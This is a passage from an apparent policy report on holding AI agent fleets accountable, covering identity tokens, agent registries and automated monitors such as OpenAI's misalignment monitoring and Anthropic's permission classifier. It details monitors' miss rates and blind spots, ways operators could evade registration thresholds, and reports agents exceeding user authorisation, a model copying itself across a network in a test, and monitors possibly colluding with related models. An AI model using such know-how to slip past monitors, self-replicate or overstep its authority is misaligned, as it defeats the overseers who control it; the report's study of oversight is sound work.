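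A trusted intermediary could keep names confidential, but its database would attract thieves. Moltbook's database exposed 35,000 email addresses. SAGA's Provider doesn't see what agents write to each other, but it can see which agents request contact, and when. Short-lived tokens limit the harm if one is stolen, but agents have to request new ones more often, which gives the Provider a more detailed record it could use for surveillance.

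People who run open-source agents on their own computers may have no company to vouch for them and no suitable hardware. Drake proposes a free, software-only tier for them, but it helps only if websites accept it. Websites could accept it for harmless actions and require a verified identity for payments or deletions. They will probably have to enforce such a rule themselves, since people who control their own agents can remove any identification the developer built in.

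Better key management can reduce theft. In September 2026, NIST (2026) completed guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. They apply to software in general and cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*). A hardware key is also much harder to copy, but an attacker who takes over the agent doesn't need to copy the key, because the agent will use it on the attacker's behalf. The trail then leads to an owner who did nothing wrong, but it is still useful because the owner is the person who can shut the agent down and investigate.

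### What the named person can answer for

A valid identity reveals very little about what an agent did. Ramil and colleagues note that SPIFFE, for example, shows which software container is running, but not which model is inside it or how that model behaves. If Alice's agent pays a fraudster, its signature shows that the payment request came from an agent registered to her. The agent may have misread an invoice, followed instructions hidden in an email, or done exactly what Alice asked. To find out, someone has to read a record of what the agent saw and did.

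The person named may also be an owner only on paper. A company could register its whole fleet to a junior employee, or to a subsidiary with no money. One threat that Ramil and colleagues want to counter is that owners will deny having authorised an agent, and signatures make this harder. But a signature doesn't show that the owner understood the agent or could control it. Binding the agent to the company or an insurer as well would help, because an insurer that pays for the damage has a reason to check how the company supervises its agents.

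In the team of five, each person would be the named owner of 400 agents, which together take 480,000 actions a day. If one agent in a hundred prompts a complaint each day, each owner receives four complaints. At an hour per investigation, these take up four of the owner's six daily review hours, leaving two for reviewing everything else.

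## Deciding what to register

A registry would let someone with a complaint about an agent look up who runs it. Whoever sets up the registry has to decide what counts as one entry. It could list every running agent, every configuration (a particular combination of model, instructions, tools and permissions), every deployment (a configuration put to work for one purpose under one manager) or only the operator. A more detailed list gives more information but goes out of date faster. For outsiders, an entry for the operator and one for each risky deployment are probably enough, provided the operator's own logs show which configuration took each action. But a registry is of little use unless banks, platforms and websites turn away unregistered agents.

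### Four possible units

Suppose the team of five runs its 2,000 agents in 20 configurations and 50 deployments. It replaces each agent after a week, and it changes each configuration once a week and each deployment once a quarter.

| Unit | Current entries | New or changed entries a year | What an investigator could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running agent | 2,000 | 104,000 | Which copy acted |
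| Configuration | 20 | 1,040 | Which model and instructions it used, and which other agents share them |
| Deployment | 50 | 200 | What the agent was for and who managed it |
| Operator | 1 | Fewer than one | Whom to contact or sue |

At the rate assumed earlier, subagents would add 175 million entries a year. Even without them, the team would need 333 hours a week to register its running agents at ten minutes per entry, more than the 210 hours it has for all its reviews. Registering configurations would take a little over three hours a week, and registering deployments about 40 minutes. Software could fill in each agent's model version and start time, but a person still has to keep its purpose and its manager's name up to date.

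An outdated entry can also mislead investigators. If someone changed an agent's instructions on Tuesday and the registry still shows Monday's version, they will look for the error in the wrong text. A registry of configurations therefore has to keep every old version with its dates. It also lets an operator that finds a faulty instruction in one agent look up all the others that share it, about 100 per configuration in this fleet.

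*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that an agent's identity bind together its operator, network address, model or software version, authority over a digital wallet, permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour. These change at very different rates, so a single entry holding them all would become outdated whenever the fastest-changing one did. Separate records that refer to each other are easier to maintain.

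It can also be unclear where one agent ends and another begins. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a person who lets an AI agent speed up their home internet. The agent starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's agents and sends small ones to probe the router. Three months later, the FBI visits because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody can say whether the original and its copies were one agent or 18.

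Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which ties each action to a human, from "thick" identity, which separates agents from each other by their goals. Thick identity would let the law penalise an agent directly, for example by taking its money. To provide both, they propose the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. Only actions that carry the company's digital certificate would legally count as its own, so the registered unit would be the company, however many copies work for it. Arbel and colleagues expect agents to guard the certificate, because the agents would need the company's money and computing power to achieve their goals.

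That is a prediction about future agents. The team of five needs only thin identity to answer for its fleet. An owner could also spread a fleet over many A-corps that hold almost no money, so that someone who wins a claim collects almost nothing.

### A registry of agents and the legal persons behind them

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes that operators register each agent to an identified legal person, ideally when they create it. A founding document, which the paper compares to a birth certificate, records who created the agent and with what authority. A second document sets out what the agent may do, when it must ask a person and how to shut it down. Software attached to the agent, called the "legal interlock", checks each legally significant action against these documents, then allows it, denies it, passes it to a person or refers it to a central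 system that holds the agent's full records.

Each subagent gets a child entry under the agent that started it and can never have wider authority than its parent. If the operator revokes the parent's authority, its subagents lose theirs too. The child entry outlasts the subagent, so an operator can't escape liability by using agents that exist for only a few seconds. This is in effect a registry of running agents and subagents, so software would have to create nearly all the entries.

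The public could search the registry by agent, but not by a person's name. A search would show that someone is accountable for the agent without showing who. The registrar would know the person's name, and a company that deals with the agent would learn it from the agent's credentials. Records of what the agent did would stay private.

The state could run and fund the registry, or it could set standards and accredit an independent registrar, which would presumably charge operators fees. Blycha and colleagues want the registrar to be independent of everyone who runs agents, so that a government doesn't have to take a company's word about its own agents. But a state that adopted their design would still need specifications and certification from whoever maintains the underlying protocols, currently the company Nooriam. They also predict economic benefits, which no one has yet measured.

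Blycha and colleagues describe a three-tier scheme by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach that relies more on incentives. Basic registration gives the agent an identifier. Standard registration adds its function, responsible deployer, access to data and degree of autonomy, and in return the deployer gets some legal protection. This tier is close to an entry for each deployment. Full registration also requires a bond and a procedure for disputes. The scheme imposes consequences after an agent exceeds its registered role, whereas the legal interlock is supposed to stop the agent beforehand.

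### Open registries

ERC-8004 is a standard for listing agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains. Anyone can register without proving who they are. The registrant pays a transaction fee and receives a numbered token that points to a file with the agent's name, description and network addresses. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* allows the owner to add the file after registering and to transfer the token to someone else. The file has no required field for a legal owner or the model. In the *ERC-8004* discussion thread, an AI developer called the omission of the model a big gap, because agents can behave very differently depending on which model they use.

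*ERC-8004* states that it cannot guarantee that the abilities a registered agent advertises work or are harmless. The first version (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) left users to check that an agent's web domain matched its entry.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li et al., 2026) examined all 173,473 registrations on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Only 3% of entries on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that declared at least one service. That is roughly 12,000 agents, or 7% of the total. Declaring a service doesn't prove that it works. On Ethereum, 53% of entries never pointed to a file. Owners who added one later almost always did so within a day, so an entry that is still empty after that will probably stay empty.

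*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) reports an even lower figure for the earliest registrations. Of the first 10,000 entries, 2,144 linked to a description file, and the researchers could retrieve and read only 72 of these files.

The recorded owner is often not the operator either. On Ethereum, the top 1% of wallets held 58.5% of the entries, and almost half of all entries came from batch transactions that registered up to 182 agents at a time. Some of the largest registrants are platforms. An account associated with one of them, Nookplot, registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to other addresses. An investigator who followed the original registration would have found the platform, not whoever runs the agent.

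ERC-8004 also lets clients rate agents, which could in principle make up for the missing identities. The rules stop an agent's owner or operator from rating it from their own address, but not from a different one. For the typical agent, one fake rating was enough to raise the average score above 90 out of 100, at a cost of about a quarter of a cent on Base. Xiong and colleagues flagged 90.6% of reviewers on Base as probably coordinated because the same wallet had first funded them. This test may also flag unrelated people who got their first money from the same exchange. Still, over 98% of ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a task. The researchers recommend a standard test of whether an agent is live, so that directories can hide those that aren't.

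Other groups want to list agents in the domain name system, the internet's address book. Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben* describes several competing proposals. Verisign's proposal would help software find an agent and connect to it. Identity Digital's would give each agent a lasting identity with a responsible party behind it, which outsiders could trace even after the domain changed hands. Under the Groundmark project's proposal, an agent would sign its requests, and an identity service would confirm who operates the agent and publish how it checked, without a central registry.

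Infoblox and GoDaddy back two further designs, partly to keep a few vendors from controlling the list (Lagonsin, 2026, *Infoblox & GoDaddy back open standards for AI agents*). The IETF held a special session on the subject in July but had not yet formed a working group when Domain Brief reported on it. The identity check matters more than the listing, because a domain by itself is weak evidence of who is accountable. Its owner can create any number of names under it.

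### Private inventories

An organisation can also keep its own list of agents. According to Malay Mail (2026), Singapore's Government Technology Agency is building a registry of the agents used by around 150,000 public officers. The registry will record who owns each agent and what it does, as GovInsider's *Singapore gears up to scale public sector's use of AI agents* also reports.

An employer can enforce such a list more easily than a state can, because it controls the passwords, networks and budgets that agents need and can refuse them to any unlisted agent. But if it relies on staff to report their agents, the list will be incomplete. Blycha and colleagues believe that staff in most organisations already use agents without approval. The employer could check its list against the credentials it has issued and the bills it pays for models, and investigate any agent missing from the list.

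Outsiders can't consult a private inventory, and a dishonest operator could alter it after an incident. To make alterations detectable, an operator could send a dated cryptographic fingerprint of the inventory to an outside party every day. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the agents, but the outside party could later use it to detect any change to the record.

| Type of registry | Who runs it | Who pays | What it can enforce |
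|---|---|---|---|
| National legal registry | The state or an accredited registrar | Taxpayers or, presumably, operators | Penalties, if a law requires registration |
| ERC-8004 | Software on a blockchain | Whoever registers | Only the token's owner or a delegate can change the entry |
| Domain names | Domain registries | The domain's owner | Loss of the domain |
| Private inventory | The employer | The employer | Loss of access to the employer's systems |

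### What the law requires

No general duty to register AI agents seems to be in force in the EU, the US or China. In Singapore, the MP Tin Pei Ling proposed a registry in November 2026 that would let others verify an agent's identity and mandate. The government supported the proposal's aims but said only that it would assess whether a national registry may eventually be needed, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). In the same debate, the minister Jasmin Lau said China, the US and Estonia were also exploring ways to give agents trusted identities.

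The closest duty in the EU is in Articles 49 and 71 of the AI Act. Providers of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those used in education or justice, must register themselves and the system in an EU database before offering it. The high-risk rules for these systems apply from December 2027. Each entry identifies a product and its provider, so if the team of five bought a listed system and ran 2,000 copies, the database would show one system. Blycha and colleagues point out that the database also doesn't link the entry to what the system does in use, and that most agents probably fall outside Annex III.

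Gardhouse and colleagues argue that rules built around separate models or systems will probably miss risks that come from how people deploy agents. They also expect agents to widen the information gaps between the company that makes the model, the company that builds the system and the company that uses it. Both are reasons to register deployments, because only the organisation that uses an agent is likely to know its current purpose and permissions.

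Labels are more common than registration. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people who interact with them know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. California prohibits using an undisclosed bot to mislead people into a purchase or a vote. China requires labels on AI-generated content, and it also requires providers to register recommendation algorithms that could sway public opinion. People can learn from a label that they are dealing with an AI, but generally not who is accountable for it.

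Registering the developers of large models serves another purpose. The AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission when it trains a general-purpose model above a certain computing threshold. The Commission can then check how the developer tests and secures the model. A complete list of such developers would be short and fairly stable, but it would not show that the team of five runs 2,000 agents on one of those developers' models.

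### The precedent of trading algorithms

EU financial law has required identifiers for trading algorithms since January 2018 and combines several of the units above. Under Article 17 of MiFID II, the main EU directive on financial markets, a firm that trades by algorithm must notify its national regulator and the regulator of each exchange it uses, which in effect registers the operator.

The firm also gives each algorithm an identifier. Delegated Regulation 2017/590 requires each set of code or trading strategy to have its own identifier, whatever markets it trades in, and bars the firm from reusing that identifier for another algorithm. The unit identified is therefore close to a configuration, and its identifier stays the same however often the algorithm trades.

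In each trade report, the firm then uses these identifiers to state which person or algorithm within the firm made the investment decision and which carried out the trade. If several took part in carrying it out, the firm names the one with primary responsibility, using criteria it set in advance. Separate rules require the firm to know which algorithm, and which trader, trading desk or client, is responsible for each order it sends to an exchange. The firm can then cancel a faulty algorithm's orders without stopping the other algorithms.

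The trade reports go to the national regulator by the end of the next working day. Exchanges also keep the identifiers for orders, including those that never led to a trade, and give them to regulators on request. The public does not see the trade reports or the order identifiers.

With these records, an investigator can separate one algorithm's orders from the firm's other activity. In spoofing, for example, a trader tries to move the price by placing orders they intend to cancel. An investigator can use the identifiers to see that one algorithm placed large sell orders, cancelled them and then bought at the lower price. There is little public evidence on how many cases the identifiers have helped to detect, because regulators seldom explain how a case began. The identifiers are easier to justify for investigating suspicious trading than for discovering it.

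If the team of five copied this system, it would attach one of 20 configuration codes to each of its 2.4 million daily actions and would not have to register any running agent. The team would learn less from the codes than a trading firm does, though, because language-model agents with the same configuration can behave differently depending on what they read. Each firm also makes up its own identifiers, so an outside regulator can't tell from them that two firms use the same faulty algorithm. A shared registry for agents would need common names for at least the models.

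The trading rules also work because exchanges control who may trade on them. An algorithm can reach the market only through a firm that the exchange has admitted, and that firm can lose its access. Most websites, by contrast, are open to anyone.

### Who would turn unregistered agents away

People who want to use agents for fraud have good reason not to register them, and agents that nobody controls have good reason to stay unregistered. Blycha and colleagues cite an Anthropic test in which an openly available model copied itself to all eight computers in a network in four of five trials, although the researchers had made breaking in trivially easy. Blycha and colleagues concede that a registry would not stop such an agent from taking over devices. They argue that the agent would still need computing power, money or data from others, who could refuse to deal with it because it has no valid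 entry. But an agent can steal computing power without dealing with anyone who would check the registry.

A website also has to recognise that a visitor is an agent before refusing it. An agent that uses an ordinary browser can pose as a person, and the site can prevent this only by asking everyone for proof of identity. Most sites would lose too many visitors that way. Banks are better placed to enforce registration because they already verify who holds each account, but for the same reason they need it less. A registry could still add a record of what the holder allowed the agent to do. Singapore's central bank is developing a system for this purpose, which checks an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through and keeps a record for auditors.

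Other businesses have little reason to be the first to refuse unregistered agents. If only 5% of agents are registered, a shop that refuses the rest turns away 95% of its agent customers, and its competitors will serve them. That loss falls to 5% once 95% are registered. So registration will probably not spread by itself, even if everyone would benefit once it had. A law could get it started by requiring a few businesses that large fleets can hardly avoid, such as banks and companies that rent out computing power, to refuse unregistered agents. Such a law would still miss agents that run on their owners' machines.

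A registry can be useful even if no criminal registers. Some of the harm from agents will come from honest operators who don't know that something has gone wrong. If one of the team's agents floods a supplier with duplicate orders, the supplier mainly needs to reach someone who can stop the agent. A registry entry listing a contact who answers within minutes would meet that need without any threat of refusal.

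### Thresholds and split fleets

Lawmakers could spare small operators by requiring registration only above a certain fleet size, but this rule would be easy to evade. If registration were required from 1,000 agents, the team of five could avoid it by dividing its 2,000 agents among three companies or by merging them into fewer, busier agents. To prevent splitting, the law would have to count all agents under common control as one fleet, and regulators would have to find out who controls each company.

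Xiong and colleagues face a similar problem with fake reviewers, who can open as many wallets as they like. They suggest grouping wallets by the source of their money and limiting each group's influence. A regulator could likewise treat agents as one fleet if the same party pays for their computing. An operator could still conceal its role by paying through several parties, but it would have to do so for every bill.

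A threshold based on risk would be harder to evade by splitting up a fleet. Suppose registration is required for any agent that can move money, delete other people's records or publish code. Dividing the fleet wouldn't avoid this requirement, because each part would still contain such agents. The operator could instead split the actions. If agents may pay up to €1,000 without registration, one could send ten payments of €900. The limit therefore has to apply to the operator's total payments over a period such as a month, which nobody can calculate without knowing which agents belong to the operator.

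Operators could also understate their agents' risk. The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring providers to register an Annex III system even if they decide it is not high-risk, which gives regulators a list of such claims to check.

The two approaches work best together. Every operator would register once and add an entry for each deployment above the risk threshold. If ten of the team's 50 deployments were above it, the team would have 11 entries and spend about seven hours a year updating them.

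## Screening all activity with automated monitors

A supplier who looks up an agent's owner in a registry has usually been harmed already. Catching harm sooner requires examining what the agents do, and the team of five can examine only 0.0375% of it. Monitors are automated systems, often AI models themselves, that can check all of the activity and either flag suspicious actions for a person or block them. The team still has to deal with the harmful actions a monitor misses and the false alarms it raises. At the error rates Anthropic first published for its own monitor, the team would get more than ten times as many false alarms as it could review, so the monitor would have to handle most cases alone.

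### How a monitor decides

An agent's record contains the user's instructions, the agent's written reasoning, its tool calls (commands it sends to other software) and their results. The operator's software sends some or all of this to the monitor, with written rules on what counts as a violation. The monitor returns a verdict, often with a short reason.

If the monitor runs before an action, the software waits for the result and cancels the action if the monitor flags it. This delays every action, so the monitor has to be fast. A monitor that runs afterwards can take longer and check what the action led to, but it can only alert someone or stop the agent from going further.

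A monitor that judges actions one at a time can miss harm that builds up over several steps. An agent's job may include reading a customer list and uploading files, but an upload right after reading the list could be a leak. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods after the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not predicted. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole run. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue.

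OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier incidents. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the misses to be minor. But it had developed the safeguards in response to those same incidents, so the replay gives little evidence of how well they would catch new kinds of failure.

### Severity levels

OpenAI's monitor grades each case from 0 to 4, because a yes-or-no monitor would put an exaggerated progress report in the same queue as a deleted database. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its Astra model, defines level 3 as behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or uploading credentials to an unapproved service. Level 4 is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan, and so far it has come up only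 in false alarms and artificial tests. The system also assigns each issue a priority and pages the security team for those with the highest priority.

In a test described in the same report, OpenAI had Astra redo the last turn of 54,218 real coding tasks in a simulated environment and ran its monitor on the results. The monitor flagged 34 tasks (0.063%) at level 3 or above and 13.62% at level 1 or 2, which gives a rough estimate of how many alerts to expect at these levels.

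Suppose each of the team's 2,000 agents finishes a task every four hours, or 12,000 tasks a day in total. At Astra's rates, the team would get about eight serious alerts and 1,600 minor ones a day. It could spend more than three hours on each serious alert, but the minor ones alone would exceed the 900 reviews it has time for. With Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, the number of serious alerts would double. The true numbers would probably be higher, because the monitor graded only the last turn of each task.

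Severity levels keep the queue short only if the monitor grades correctly. If a serious case is graded 2, it joins 1,600 others that nobody has time to read. The team could still learn from the minor flags by counting them. If one of the team's 20 configurations produces five times as many as the others, someone should probably check that configuration's instructions.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

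In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding-agent traffic for signs of misalignment. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* identifies the monitor as GPT-5.4 Thinking, which read the full record of each conversation afterwards, including the agent's reasoning. OpenAI sent the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. At the worked example's pace of 50 actions an hour, an agent could take another 25 actions before its case reached a person.

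Over five months, the system examined tens of millions of records and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, according to IT Brief Australia. That is about seven alerts a day, from fewer than one record in 10,000. Many came from OpenAI's deliberate tests, and no real conversation reached the highest severity level. A small team can investigate seven alerts a day properly, but the low number is reassuring only if the monitor misses few problems.

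OpenAI reported that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and others besides. This is weak evidence that the monitor catches harmful actions, because employees report only what they notice, and a monitor will probably flag the same obvious cases. Suppose agents take 100 harmful actions, and employees report the ten most blatant. A monitor that flags those ten and 20 of the others still misses 70% of the harmful actions. Even if the ten reports were a random sample of the harmful actions, flagging all ten would be compatible with a miss rate as high as 26%. Someone has to read unflagged records to find what both the monitor and the employees missed.

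At 99.9% coverage, the missing 0.1% came mainly from custom or local setups. In the team's fleet, 0.1% would be two unmonitored agents, and agents in unusual setups may well be the ones the operator understands least. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that 99.2% of traffic from OpenAI's coding agent Codex was eligible for monitoring, but only about 75% to 94% of other internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was.

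By September, OpenAI had expanded the system to cover all of Astra's internal work with tools, including training and testing, and was extending similar monitoring to customers' use of the model. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, lists several layers of monitoring. Activation probes first look for warning signs in a model's internal calculations. They are followed by a model that reviews the activity, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, and then people respond. This arrangement can apply checks that need little computation to everything and save the more demanding ones for suspicious cases. OpenAI also now tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current traffic. These are better tests than comparing alerts with employees' reports.

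### Anthropic's permission classifier

In Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code, actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead automatically. So do edits to files in the project folder, because users can review and undo them later. A classifier, which is an AI model given written rules, checks all other actions before they run, including shell commands, web requests and the creation of subagents.

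The classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick filter that answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the same model examines the action again and reasons before deciding. Most actions pass the filter, so few need the slower check. The default rules cover more than 20 kinds of action, including sending internal data outside, disabling logs and changing shared resources that the agent didn't create. The classifier also decides whether the user authorised the action. A request to "clean up my branches", for example, does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them.

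The classifier also checks a task when an agent hands it to a subagent. The subagent receives the instruction as if it came from a user, so an unauthorised task would appear legitimate. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything the subagent did and adds a warning to the results if something looks wrong.

#### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent's arguments can't get an action approved, and the results because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions. In Anthropic's tests, a version that also received the explanations and results performed worse. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

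Under this design, if an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports that the checker in Codex reads shortened command results and can run read-only queries. That checker could presumably find out where the job number came from.

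OpenAI's misalignment monitors read everything, including the agent's reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could see the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions. The two companies' results may differ because they measured different things. The request and the command usually show whether a user authorised a deletion, but some of OpenAI's tests measured whether monitors could tell what had influenced an agent's answer, which its actions rarely reveal. Reasoning may also become less useful to monitors, since Astra writes less of it than its predecessor and more often leaves out the evidence they need.

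#### Error rates

In March 2026, Anthropic published the classifier's error rates. It measured false positives on 10,000 actions from its employees' real sessions, and misses on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
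| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number". With only 52 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

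Ji and colleagues independently tested the classifier on deliberately ambiguous requests and found that it missed a far larger share of unauthorised actions. An operator whose staff give agents vague instructions should therefore expect the classifier to miss more than 17% of them.

By August, Anthropic had added several rules and checks to the classifier, which is now supposed to block the agent from sending code or secrets outside even if the user asks. It also checks whether a code repository is public before the agent uploads to it, and whether a command would discard unsaved changes. The safety organisation Apollo Research attacked the classifier with artificial cases before and after Anthropic strengthened it, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed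 about 2% of those the old version had caught.

The 17% comes from the 52 earlier cases, which were real overreach. Neither Apollo's 7% nor the 11% that the classifier missed in the experiment with 1,053 testers replaces it, because Apollo's cases were artificial attacks and the commands in that experiment were clearly dangerous.

### The arithmetic of alerts

A false-positive rate of 0.4% sounds low, but the team's fleet takes 2.4 million actions a day.

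- False alerts per day: 2,400,000 × 0.4% = 9,600
- Possible reviews per day: 900
- Highest false-positive rate the team can handle: 900 ÷ 2,400,000 = 0.0375%

Anthropic's false-positive rate of 0.4% amounts to about 40 in 10,000 actions, so by chance alone the true number could be anywhere from 7,000 to 13,000 alerts a day. Even at a rate of 0.0375%, the team would spend all its time on false alarms.

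Real alerts would also be hard to find. If the fleet takes ten dangerous actions a day and the monitor catches 83% of them, about eight of the day's 9,600 alerts are real, or one in 1,160. Someone who reviews 180 alerts a day would see a real one about every six days, rarely enough for their attention to fade.

Still, the team would do much better than without a monitor. If it reviewed 900 of the alerts at random and recognised 13.6% of the real ones, it would catch a dangerous action about every nine days instead of every five years.

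An operator can reduce false positives by setting the monitor to flag less, but it will then miss more. Anthropic's second stage cut false positives about twentyfold but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%, or roughly eight percentage points for each tenfold cut. The team would need about one more tenfold cut in false positives.

| Monitor | False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Dangerous actions missed |
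|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 204,000 | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 9,600 | 17% |
| Within the team's capacity | 0.0375% | 900 | About 25%, if the trend holds |

The 25% is only a guess, because two points can't establish a trend.

Anthropic avoids most of these reviews by letting the agent respond to a block itself. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. Claude Code asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In the team's fleet, each agent would be wrongly blocked about every five hours and would usually find another way to continue.

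The limit of 20 is a problem in long sessions, because an agent that runs without a break would reach it after about 100 hours through false positives alone. Across 2,000 agents, that makes 480 escalations a day, but the team can handle only 180 at ten minutes each. If every agent started a new session each day, hardly any would reach 20 through false positives, but an agent that kept attempting something harmful would also have its count reset. In a large fleet, Claude Code would probably run without a user interface, in which case it can't escalate to a person and ends the process.

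### Auditing only selected actions

A monitor that reads every action also costs money. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) tests a cheaper approach in which simple rules choose the actions that an AI auditor examines. Some rules match a single action, such as a shell command containing certain words. Others match a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out. The auditor reads the agent's recent record and judges the chosen action harmless, suspicious or malicious. One malicious verdict or three suspicious ones flag the run.

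The researchers did not write the rules by hand. They started with a single rule that selected every action that could change something or send information out. An AI model then proposed revisions to the rules and the auditor's instructions, based on harmful runs that the system had missed and safe runs that it had flagged. The system accepted a revision only if it increased

J = TPR − FPR − 0.1 × C/C₀

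where TPR is the share of unsafe runs caught, FPR is the share of safe runs wrongly flagged, C is the average number of tokens used for auditing, and C₀ is that number at the start.

They tested the result on 149 recorded runs of office tasks, 81 of them unsafe.

| What the auditor examined | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.2 | 47,800 |
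| Actions chosen by the starting rule | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.6 | 34,000 |
| Actions chosen by the revised rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.3 | 14,600 |

With the revised rules, the system used 69% fewer tokens and caught seven fewer unsafe runs. The full audit caught ten unsafe runs that this system missed. In five of them, the rules had skipped the decisive action. Two of the skipped actions were browser clicks, for which the log gave the button's number without its text. In the other five runs, the auditor reviewed the relevant actions but underrated their severity.

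The catch rates partly depend on safety filters run by the company that provides the auditing model. The filters blocked some records with harmful content, and Zhang and colleagues counted each block as a detection. Of the selective system's 59 detections, 14 came only from these blocks. Excluding these blocks, the selective system's catch rate could be as low as 55.6%, and the full audit's as low as 64.2%. In one case, the filter blocked a record because the task asked for screenshots to be taken "silently", and let it through once the researchers removed that word.

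The false alarm rate also varied widely. The revised rules flagged 5.9% of safe runs in the final test, but 24.2% in an earlier check on other runs. At 12,000 tasks a day, those rates would produce about 700 and 2,900 false alerts respectively. The auditor examined only about eight actions per run, so the team's tasks of 200 actions would also give it many more chances to be wrong.

Whether the savings are worth the extra misses depends on what the agents cost. The full audit used about 5,900 tokens per action, or 14 billion tokens a day for the team's fleet. If tokens cost $2 per million, which is a guess, the full audit would cost about $28,000 a day, and selective auditing would save about $19,000 of that. If the agents cost $22 an hour each, like the research agents at Anthropic, the fleet costs over a million dollars a day. The team would give up nearly nine percentage points of detection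 to save about 2% of that cost. For agents that can do serious damage, the full audit looks like the better choice. Selective auditing makes more sense if the agents are much cheaper, or if checking every action would slow them down too much.

### Shared blind spots

*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) points out that developers often build monitors from their own models. If the agent and its monitor run on the same or closely related models, they may make the same mistakes. For example, if the agent reads a vague request as permission to delete something, the monitor may read it the same way. A more serious worry is that a model with aims of its own might not report a copy of itself.

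One way to reduce the chance that a monitor shares the agent's aims is to use a different model as the monitor. An older model is less likely to share those aims, but it may not understand what a more capable agent is doing. A model from another company may differ more, although it probably learned from much of the same text.

An operator can also use several monitors. OpenAI does most of its monitoring with its most capable models, but it checks each record several times with different monitors, including older models. How much this helps depends on whether the monitors miss the same cases. Suppose two monitors each miss 17% of dangerous actions and wrongly flag 0.4% of harmless ones.

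| Rule | Missed, if errors are independent | Missed, if errors are identical | False alerts a day, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert if either monitor flags | 3% | 17% | 19,200 |
| Alert only if both flag | 31% | 17% | 38 |

If both monitors make identical errors, the second changes nothing, and the team still gets 9,600 false alerts. Real monitors' errors probably overlap only in part. An operator can measure the overlap in missed cases by running both monitors on the same planted cases and counting how many both miss. Monitors that look at different evidence, such as one that reads actions and another that probes the model's internal calculations, may share fewer errors than two models that read the same record.

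Fixed rules in ordinary software aren't affected by a model's misunderstandings. For example, a rule against agents deleting files outside their own folders applies no matter how reasonable a deletion seems. But rules catch only what their writers anticipated, as the two browser clicks in Zhang and colleagues' test show.

Monika_j and Hobbhahn want independent evaluators to work inside AI companies and test their claims about monitoring. The evaluators would check, among other things, whether monitoring covers all internal use, whether it would detect an agent acting on its own, and whether the monitors can be trusted. Apollo Research has announced a pilot of this approach with OpenAI. Such testing could reveal weaknesses that a company has overlooked or has little reason to look for, though few operators outside the large AI companies could afford it.

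Spot checks by people depend least on any model. A person who reads unflagged records may find a kind of harm that every monitor misses. People have blind spots too, and in Anthropic's experiment they did even worse than usual on commands the classifier had allowed. But they can take their time over a few records, ask colleagues what an agent was supposed to do, and check whether its work is correct. The team would have to reserve some of its 900 daily reviews for spot checks, because alerts would otherwise use them all.

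## Auditing a random sample

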